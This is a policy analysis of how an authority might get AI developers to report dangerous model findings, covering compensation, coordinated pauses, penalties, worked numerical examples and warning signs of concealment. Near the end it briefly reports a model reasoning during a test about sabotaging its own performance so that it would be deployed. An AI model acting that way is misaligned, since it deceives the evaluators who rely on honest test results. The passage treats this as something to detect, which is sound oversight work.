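|---|---|---|
| How carefully to build and contain the model | Inspected precautions | Leave part of the loss with the developer |
| Whether to run a required test | Fine for a missing test | None, or very little |
| Whether to report the result | Detection and the concealment penalty | Make up what they can't achieve |

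### Which losses to cover

The US government compensates farmers for what their slaughtered animals would have been worth if healthy, but not for the business they lose while their barns are empty. Gramig and colleagues explain that officials deliberately exclude lost business so that farmers still have a reason to prevent disease.

The best losses to cover for an AI developer are the cost of idle computers and the wages of staff who can't work, because an auditor can check them. Losses in competitive position and future sales are much harder to verify. Leaving these losses out also means the developer still bears part of the total loss.

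The checkable losses could be large enough on their own. If, as assumed earlier, the paused computers cost $10 million a day and half of them can switch to other work, a 180-day halt wastes $900 million of computing. Wages of $0.5 million a day bring the total to $990 million, just over the $970 million needed at p = 0.3.

The authority should pay a fixed daily rate based on the computers the project was using before the finding. Paying only for idle computers would give the developer a reason to leave them idle. With a fixed rate, a developer that found other work for the computers would still receive the full payment.

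### Precautions as a condition

The bird-flu rules suggest several conditions for a scheme to compensate AI developers. Before any dangerous finding, the developer should have an isolated test environment, monitoring that someone acts on, and strong protection against model theft. Outside inspectors should try to break these protections, since APHIS found that paper audits didn't show how well farms were following their plans. After a halt, the inspectors should return every six months.

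A developer that violates a restriction should lose its compensation, as a farmer does for breaking quarantine. The authority also shouldn't pay for a training run that the developer began after learning that a similar model was dangerous, much as the government won't pay for birds that a farmer moves into an infected zone.

The payment could also shrink with each day between the first alarming result and the report, like the payments in Belgium and the Netherlands. But the authority shouldn't treat a dangerous ability as proof of carelessness, because new abilities can appear without anyone intending them. An escape through a fault that staff already knew about is better evidence of carelessness.

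These conditions conflict with the purpose of the payment. A careless developer that expects no payment will again compare the $2.1 billion cost of a halt with the $1.13 billion cost of silence, and hide the finding. The authority may therefore learn least about the developers that most need supervision.

Better detection eases this conflict. At p = 0.6, the authority can withhold almost all of the payment from a careless developer and still expect a report. At p = 0.3, it would have to pay even careless developers about $0.97 billion and offer careful ones somewhat more. That would preserve both incentives but be hard to defend in public.

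### Paying for danger that a company created

A high enough payment can encourage people to produce what the government wants to eliminate. Kuchler and Hamm warned that farmers could breed animals for infection if the payment made it profitable. They thought this was unlikely for scrapie because scientists didn't know how the disease spread. But AI developers know a good deal about how to make a model better at hacking, so a high enough payment could encourage them to do it.

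A developer with an unsuccessful product faces a similar temptation. If few customers want its dangerous model, a halt might cost it only $0.3 billion, and a flat payment of $0.97 billion would give it a profit of $0.67 billion for reporting. The authority can prevent this by capping the payment at half of the developer's total estimated loss. The cap would still allow $1.05 billion in the $2.1 billion case, and no developer would gain from a halt unless the estimate was more than twice its real loss. The authority should also refuse a second payment to a developer that repeats the same mistake, and exclude models that a developer trained to be dangerous.

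Many people will object that the public shouldn't have to pay companies to stop endangering it. Michigan State University's *Qingdao Cull Indemnity* lists several reasons for paying farmers, including fairness to owners whose animals were infected through no fault of their own. AI developers have a weaker claim, since they chose to build the model and expected to profit from it. Payment could also weaken the principle that companies should bear the costs of the risks they create.

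The main reply is that the payment gets developers to tell the authority about dangerous models, which it can already halt once it knows about them. Without it, developers facing a detection probability of 0.3 would hide these findings, and the authority would miss seven in ten. A developer that receives $0.97 billion still loses $1.13 billion from the halt, so it would have done better to build a safe model.

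The reply only partly answers the objection. The scheme would also pay developers who would have reported without payment. The case for paying also depends on detection being poor, and the authority has a duty to improve detection. Payment is therefore easiest to justify as a temporary measure for the worst findings, funded by the industry.

### Who should pay

If an authority has to compensate halted developers from its own budget, it has a reason not to find anything dangerous. Kuchler and Hamm give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which until 1988 had to compensate the owners of any pesticide it suspended in an emergency. Three pesticides left the market under this rule. Nobody knows whether the agency would have suspended more if someone else had paid. An authority that halts AI developers should not have to fund their compensation itself.

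An industry fund would separate the two decisions and spare taxpayers the cost. If one halt every four years requires $0.97 billion in compensation, the fund needs about $243 million a year, or about $49 million from each of five large developers. If the probability of detection is 0.6, the fund needs $10 million a year in total. Each developer's levy could rise with the computing power it uses for training and fall if its precautions pass inspection.

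A fund with five members can't spread risk very widely. If two developers have similar models, both may have to halt in the same month, before the fund has collected enough to compensate one. The government would have to lend the fund the difference. Each report would also cost the members money, which gives them a reason to discourage one another from reporting.

*Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* mentions a similar proposal for disease outbreaks, a global fund to compensate countries that report them and help those countries respond. Such a fund could have paid South Africa for some of the tourism it lost after reporting Omicron.

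Private insurers would charge careless developers more, whereas taxpayers fund livestock payments and farmers pay no premium that reflects their risk. Insurers would also want to inspect test environments before offering cover, and might discover things the authority had missed. But they would have very few customers and almost no past halts from which to calculate premiums, and they could face several claims at once. The insured company would also run the test that triggers the claim.

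Insurance could also undermine the other instruments. If a policy covered the whole cost of a halt, the developer would lose its reason to take precautions, even if the authority had set its own payment correctly. Regulators would so have to limit what private policies can cover. An industry fund with a government credit line seems the most practical choice until insurers have more experience.

### Whether the law requires payment

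The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This requirement covers the slaughter of livestock, and Michigan State University describes payment as constitutionally required when the government takes an animal permanently. An order to delete a model would resemble slaughter more than a temporary halt does, because a halted developer keeps the model.

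American courts don't automatically require governments to pay for temporary restrictions on property. In a 2002 case about building bans around Lake Tahoe that lasted 32 months in total, the Supreme Court held that judges must weigh circumstances such as the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the purpose of the restriction. Governments have often been able to stop dangerous uses of property without paying. A developer halted for a few months over a confirmed danger would probably lose a claim for compensation, but one halted for years on weak evidence might win.

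European law also seems unlikely to require payment for a justified halt. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, taking property normally requires compensation, but controlling its use often doesn't. In a 2003 case about Scottish fish farms, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that authorities could order diseased stock destroyed without paying the owners. A halt would still have to be proportionate to the danger.

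Legislators can pay even when no constitution requires it, as Britain does for livestock. It is useful that developers have no right to full compensation, because legislators can then pay part of the loss and attach conditions. Full payment for a $2.1 billion halt would exceed the $1.6 billion limit in the earlier example and remove the developer's reason to take the precaution.

### Stopping rivals too

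An authority can also compensate a developer without paying it anything, by stopping its rivals as well. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose a scheme of this kind, although they designed it mainly to contain dangerous models. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, along with similar models.
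3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer and any outside investigators analyse the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The pause also covers access to similar models already on sale and the publication of related research. Other AI work can continue, but Alaga and Schuett don't define how similar a model must be for the pause to apply to it.

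They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce it.

| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer, by publishing the result | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The developer | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
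| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the voluntary version the easiest to start but also the weakest. A contract adds penalties, but a developer could decide to pay them and carry on. They see the shared auditor as a promising compromise between what would work and what developers might accept. They think the law should eventually require pauses.

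Suppose $1.0 billion of the halt's $2.1 billion cost comes from falling behind rivals. If the rivals stop for the same period, the halt costs the reporting developer $1.1 billion, and the payment needed at p = 0.3 falls from $0.97 billion to $0.27 billion.

Silence also becomes less attractive, because a rival may report the same ability and halt everyone. If there is an independent 40 per cent chance of this, a silent developer faces a 58 per cent chance of the halt. Silence then costs about $1.14 billion, slightly more than the $1.1 billion cost of reporting, so the developer reports without any payment.

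But if four rivals each lose $1.1 billion, a shared pause imposes $4.4 billion of losses to save $0.7 billion in compensation. It is worthwhile only if the rivals' models are probably dangerous too. Alaga and Schuett argue that similar models are likely to develop similar abilities, and this is a better reason for a shared pause than protecting the developer that reported.

The cost of a pause to rivals can also create pressure to stay silent. Some AI companies sell computing power to competitors or own shares in them, and investors may hold stakes in several, so they would all lose money if a report led to a pause. A shared auditor would face similar pressure, since one failed test could anger all its clients. Reporting straight to a regulator would help, especially if the regulator doesn't announce which developer's result started the pause.

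A shared pause could reward false alarms as well. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might trigger a pause to delay its competitors, or a lagging one to catch up. If a pause costs a lagging developer $0.2 billion and the chance to catch up is worth $0.5 billion, the developer gains from reporting a danger that doesn't exist. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. The authority should also have a second team repeat the test before halting other developers, unless the danger is immediate.

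The authority could then give each rival ten days to test its own similar models, and let those that pass resume work. By the earlier figures, a ten-day stop costs $100 million, so four rivals would together lose $400 million instead of $4.4 billion. A developer would also gain much less from raising a false alarm. But if the rivals pass, the reporting developer falls behind again, and the authority may have to compensate it after all.

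Developers outside the scheme would also gain from a pause. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought it unlikely that an American pause would last long enough for Chinese companies to catch up. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind, so a six-month pause limited to American companies could erase most of the American lead. The promise to protect a reporting developer's position therefore holds only against developers the scheme covers.

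Competition law limits what developers can arrange among themselves. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the Sherman Act in the United States bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett note that American courts may not accept public safety as a defence.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer make its own commitment, share as little commercial information as possible, and have an auditor or regulator relay the test results. They also advise developers not to punish companies that refuse to join. These steps lower the legal risk, but a contract in which competitors all promise to stop work would still be legally risky. A law that lets the authority order the pause would be much safer, because each developer would be obeying the authority and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals.

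## Checking the whole design with numbers

Rules that work separately can interfere with one another when an authority combines them. The authority can check for this on paper by applying the complete schedule to hypothetical developers before applying it to real ones.

### Three developers and three findings

The schedule has three responses. A result that might be dangerous leads to a 30-day review, which costs the developer $0.2 billion on average. A confirmed dangerous ability leads to added safeguards, which cost $0.6 billion on average, and an ability that no safeguard can contain leads to a full halt, which costs $2.1 billion on average. These costs include lawsuits and other outside reactions. If the authority catches a developer hiding a finding, the developer pays $1 billion and still faces the restriction. The penalty for skipping a required test is $100 million, and the authority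 notices half of the skipped tests. At first, nobody receives compensation.

The three developers differ only in their detection probability. Alder has outside testers and talkative staff, so the authority would learn of 60 per cent of its hidden findings. Birch lets in fewer outsiders, and the authority would learn of 30 per cent. Cedar is small and secretive, and the authority would learn of only 10 per cent. Each developer expects to lose $0.2 billion from accidents if it hides a finding.

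In the table, the amount in brackets is the average cost of staying silent. A developer reports when that amount is higher than the cost at the top of the column.

| Developer | Reporting limit | Review, $0.2 billion | Safeguards, $0.6 billion | Halt, $2.1 billion | Payment needed to get the halt reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (0.6) | $2.0 billion | Reports ($0.92 billion) | Reports ($1.16 billion) | Silent ($2.06 billion) | $0.04 billion |
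| Birch (0.3) | $0.71 billion | Reports ($0.56 billion) | Reports ($0.68 billion) | Silent ($1.13 billion) | $0.97 billion |
| Cedar (0.1) | $0.33 billion | Reports ($0.32 billion) | Silent ($0.36 billion) | Silent ($0.51 billion) | $1.59 billion |

All three developers report a finding that leads to a review. Alder and Birch prefer reporting by a wide margin, but Cedar reports mainly because it fears an accident. If Cedar estimated its accident loss at less than $0.08 billion, it would hide even this finding.

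When a finding leads to safeguards, Alder saves $0.56 billion by reporting it and Birch only $0.08 billion, so a slightly higher chance of a lawsuit could stop Birch from reporting. Cedar hides the finding because doing so saves it $0.24 billion.

The last column is the difference between the cost of the halt and the cost of silence. Nobody reports a finding that leads to a halt. Birch and Cedar are clearly better off silent, but Alder's two costs differ by only $0.04 billion, far less than the error in any real estimate, so an authority should treat Alder's case as undecided.

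The developers must also be willing to test. If, as before, 60 per cent of findings are mild, 30 per cent moderate and 10 per cent severe, the average restriction costs $0.51 billion. This is below the $0.67 billion testing limit created by the fine for missing tests, so all three developers run the tests, which none of them would do without the fine.

To score the whole schedule, we use the earlier weights for harm (one for a mild finding, three for a moderate one and 20 for a severe one) and again assume that the three restrictions avert 20, 60 and 95 per cent of harm. If the three developers contribute equally, the schedule averts 32 per cent of the total harm, which is the average of 51 per cent at Alder, 35 per cent at Birch and 10 per cent at Cedar. If they reported everything, it would avert 73 per cent.

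### Changing one element at a time

Each row below changes one element and leaves the rest of the schedule alone.

| Change | New reports | Harm averted | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32% | Severe findings stay hidden |
| Detection rises by 20 points for each developer | Alder's halt, Cedar's safeguards | 51% | Cost of inspection, and less privacy for the developers |
| The halt costs $0.7 billion and averts 50% of the harm | Alder's and Birch's halts | 34% | Weaker protection after every severe finding |
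| The concealment penalty doubles to $2 billion | Alder's halt | 40% | Small companies may be unable to pay |
| A halted developer that reported gets $0.97 billion | Alder's and Birch's halts | 52% | Public or industry money, and some care |
| Rivals halt too | Alder's and Birch's halts | 59% | $1.1 billion for each rival |
| The authority's own tests find half of the dangers | Alder's halt, Cedar's safeguards | 59% | Skilled staff, and full access to models |

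Of the changes to the conditions developers face, only a higher chance of detection gets Cedar to report more. It also cuts Cedar's price for reporting a halt from $1.59 billion to $0.97 billion. Detection may already be set to improve. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, leading American companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But an auditor who reports only to the company's board doesn't raise the authority's chance of finding out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns, though, that detailed public reports from outside assessors may make developers less willing to take part voluntarily.

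If a late restriction averts only half as much harm as a prompt one, higher detection averts 44 per cent of the harm rather than 51, and payment averts 51 per cent rather than 52. Payment is less sensitive because it leads developers to report the severe findings early.

The shorter halt gets two additional severe findings reported but achieves almost nothing. Protection at Birch rises from 35 to 47 per cent, but at Alder it falls from 51 to 47 per cent, because the authority was already catching most of Alder's hidden findings and now restricts them less. Birch reports only because the shorter halt costs it $0.7 billion, just below its limit of $0.71 billion.

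Penalties are least effective where detection is poor. To get developers to report a finding that leads to a halt, the authority would need a penalty of about $1.1 billion for Alder, $4.2 billion for Birch and $16.9 billion for Cedar. Real penalties are far smaller, with a maximum under SB 53 of $1 million per violation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). With a concealment penalty that small, all three developers would still report a finding that leads to a review, but even Alder would hide one that leads to safeguards.

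Paying a developer to report its worst findings can distort how it reports moderate ones, which the table doesn't show. If the authority offers Cedar $1.59 billion to report a finding that leads to a halt, the halt would cost Cedar $0.51 billion, less than the $0.6 billion it would pay for safeguards. Cedar would then report its worst findings, hide its moderate ones, and have a reason to make a moderate finding look severe. Paying $0.24 billion towards safeguards as well would fix this by reducing their cost to Cedar to $0.36 billion. An authority that pays for the top step of its ladder therefore has to check that developers would still report accurately at the lower steps.

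The 59 per cent figure for halting rivals depends on the earlier assumption of a 40 per cent chance that a rival will report the same ability. If no rival is likely to have it, Birch stays silent and the figure falls to 40 per cent.

### When the authority has its own evidence

The last row of the table is the only one in which the authority can impose a halt without a report. If the authority's own tests find half of the dangers and Birch stays silent, Birch escapes a halt only if the authority misses both the hidden result (70 per cent likely) and the ability itself (50 per cent likely). This halves Birch's chance of escape to 35 per cent and doubles its reporting limit to $1.43 billion. Cedar's limit doubles to $0.67 billion, enough for it to report a finding that leads to safeguards.

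Neither limit reaches $2.1 billion, so both developers still hide their severe findings. But the authority now halts 65 per cent of Birch's and 55 per cent of Cedar's anyway. For the developers to report these findings, the authority's tests would have to find 66 per cent of the dangers at Birch and 84 per cent at Cedar.

If the authority could find every danger, the severity of the halt would no longer affect reporting. The developer would face the halt either way, and reporting would let it avoid the concealment penalty and a possible accident. An authority with good tests can therefore set stricter rules without discouraging reporting than one that depends on what developers tell it.

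The authority also has to act on what it finds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the only serious incidents the EU's AI Act explicitly requires authorities to respond to are those involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Action on general-purpose models is optional. If developers expect an authority to act on only half of what its tests reveal, Cedar's limit drops to $0.44 billion, and Cedar hides the safeguards finding again.

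An authority's own tests still can't replace the reporting duty, because officials will learn of an unexpected result inside the company only through a report or a leak.

### Signs that a schedule is failing

Once a schedule is in force, the authority can't see the hidden findings and has to look for indirect signs of them.

| Sign | Data needed | Innocent explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
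| Fewer reports as models grow stronger | Reports per required test, next to an outside measure of capability | Safeguards improved | Make early reports cheaper and hidden findings easier to detect |
| Scores clustered just below a threshold | Every registered run, and repeats by a second team | Developers deliberately removed the ability | Phase the restriction in |
| Less testing | Attempts, tools and computing time for each model | Automated tests need less effort | Raise the fine for missing tests |
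| Reports that follow outside discovery | Dates when the developer noticed, when it reported and when outsiders found out | The developer hadn't noticed | Start the deadline at the first alarm, and inspect the monitoring |
| Thresholds rewritten when a model reaches them | Every dated version, next to dated test results | The old threshold measured the wrong thing | Apply the old version until an independent reviewer approves the new one |

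Confirming a fall in reporting takes several quarters of data. If developers normally send 12 reports a quarter, chance alone will produce seven or fewer in about one quarter out of 11. A change in definitions can also lower the count. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that AI companies' average score on a transparency index dropped from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the index had also changed its criteria. An authority should keep a core of reportable events the same from year to year, even if it revises the rest.

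If the fall is real, the authority can try separating reports from punishment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes two Indian proposals for doing this. One is a national database of AI incidents in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty, and the other recommends tolerance towards financial firms that disclose in good faith. This should help with near misses but does less for severe findings, because Birch and Cedar fear the halt rather than a penalty.

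Clusters are easiest to see in large datasets. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) finds about 49,600 more Colombian public purchases at or just below one legal threshold than a smooth pattern would predict. But a quarter of that excess, 12,561 purchases, were exactly at the threshold, which the law allows. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) likewise warns that a jump in the data doesn't show what caused it.

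AI test scores are few and are often whole numbers of tasks. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) explains that the usual tests for manipulation assume a continuous score. Counting the scores on each side of the threshold may work better. If ten scores fall within three tasks of a threshold, and each is equally likely to land on either side, nine or more will land below it only about 1 per cent of the time. With five scores, all five will land below it 3 per cent of the time, so even that result would be much weaker evidence of manipulation.

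The model may also be deliberately scoring low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces a model's written reasoning during a test about whether to sabotage its own performance so that it would be deployed. A second team can help distinguish this from manipulation by the developer by repeating the test in a form the model is less likely to recognise.

Comparing companies can also help show whether scores are being manipulated. *Density Discontinuity Regression* (Tokdar, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found signs of manipulation around the majority threshold in American shareholder votes, with weaker signs at companies that financial analysts watched closely. If AI scores cluster at Cedar but not at Alder, manipulation is a more likely explanation than a badly placed threshold.

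Staff numbers are a poor measure of testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Missing results are better evidence. In May, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI's next three major releases had no tiers, and that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, considers this a breach of SB 53. OpenAI is confident that it complies, and it published assessments under its older framework, though the Midas Project says these leave out loss of control. OpenAI may also have done assessments without publishing them.

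The maximum fine would barely change this behaviour. In the invented example, a $1 million fine for a missing test raises the testing limit only from $111 million to $117 million.

A badly designed wait can reduce testing too. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers wait a fixed number of days before using a new model internally. Further training could continue during the wait, because stopping it would give developers a reason to set aside fewer versions of the model for testing. Developers would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, which would also give the authority a count of the versions that should have been tested.

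An authority can more easily tell why a report was late if it can see the developer's logs. Outsiders were the first to expose several of OpenAI's incidents, and without knowing when staff noticed each one, nobody can tell whether the company hid it or monitored poorly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends combining mandatory developer reports with voluntary user reports. User reports could show that some developer reports were late, but users never see unreleased models.

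Rewriting a threshold can improve it. OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after the Astra finding on the grounds that the document, mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted its systems (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A review of an earlier rewrite, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together but weak as a commitment. An authority can judge a rewrite by applying both versions to the same test result. If only the old version would restrict the model, the developer should have to justify the change before it takes effect.

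Most of the data in the table isn't available in a comparable form. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could check. An authority should therefore require a standard record from the start, because it can't later reconstruct what normal testing looked like before the rules took effect.

### What a simulation could add

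In the three-developer table, each company decides alone and never adapts. A simulation can let companies, customers and officials respond to one another. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes one with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 monthly rounds, and either language models or fixed rules make the companies' decisions.

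They used it to study what happens when evaluators keep their test questions secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction on ten of 13 tests but widened it on three. A calculation from the companies' starting abilities got the direction wrong on three tests, because the result depended on how the companies changed their research during the run. A schedule for dangerous findings could have similar side effects that a fixed table would not show, such as companies moving money from testing to secrecy.

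The simulation can't yet test such a schedule. Its regulator can commission an audit, which slows a company's research but can't block a release. The simulation also leaves out the internal tests in which developers look for dangerous abilities. Dave and colleagues outline a case in which a company promises future spending on safety and the regulator later checks, but they haven't run it. To test the schedule, someone would have to add private test results, a choice to hide them, a chance of discovery and a halt.

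Even then, the modeller would have to supply the detection probability and the cost of a halt, the two numbers hardest to measure. The answer may also depend on what makes the simulated decisions. In one small comparison, market concentration moved in opposite directions depending on whether language models or fixed rules did the planning. Dave and colleagues describe their results as hypotheses and do not claim to predict any real market.

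A simulation may be more useful for testing the signs of failure than for choosing the schedule, because its operator knows which findings each simulated company has hidden. An authority could run the same schedule many times with honest companies and with secretive ones, and record how often each sign appears. If reports fall as often among honest companies as among secretive ones, a fall in reports isn't worth an investigation by itself.
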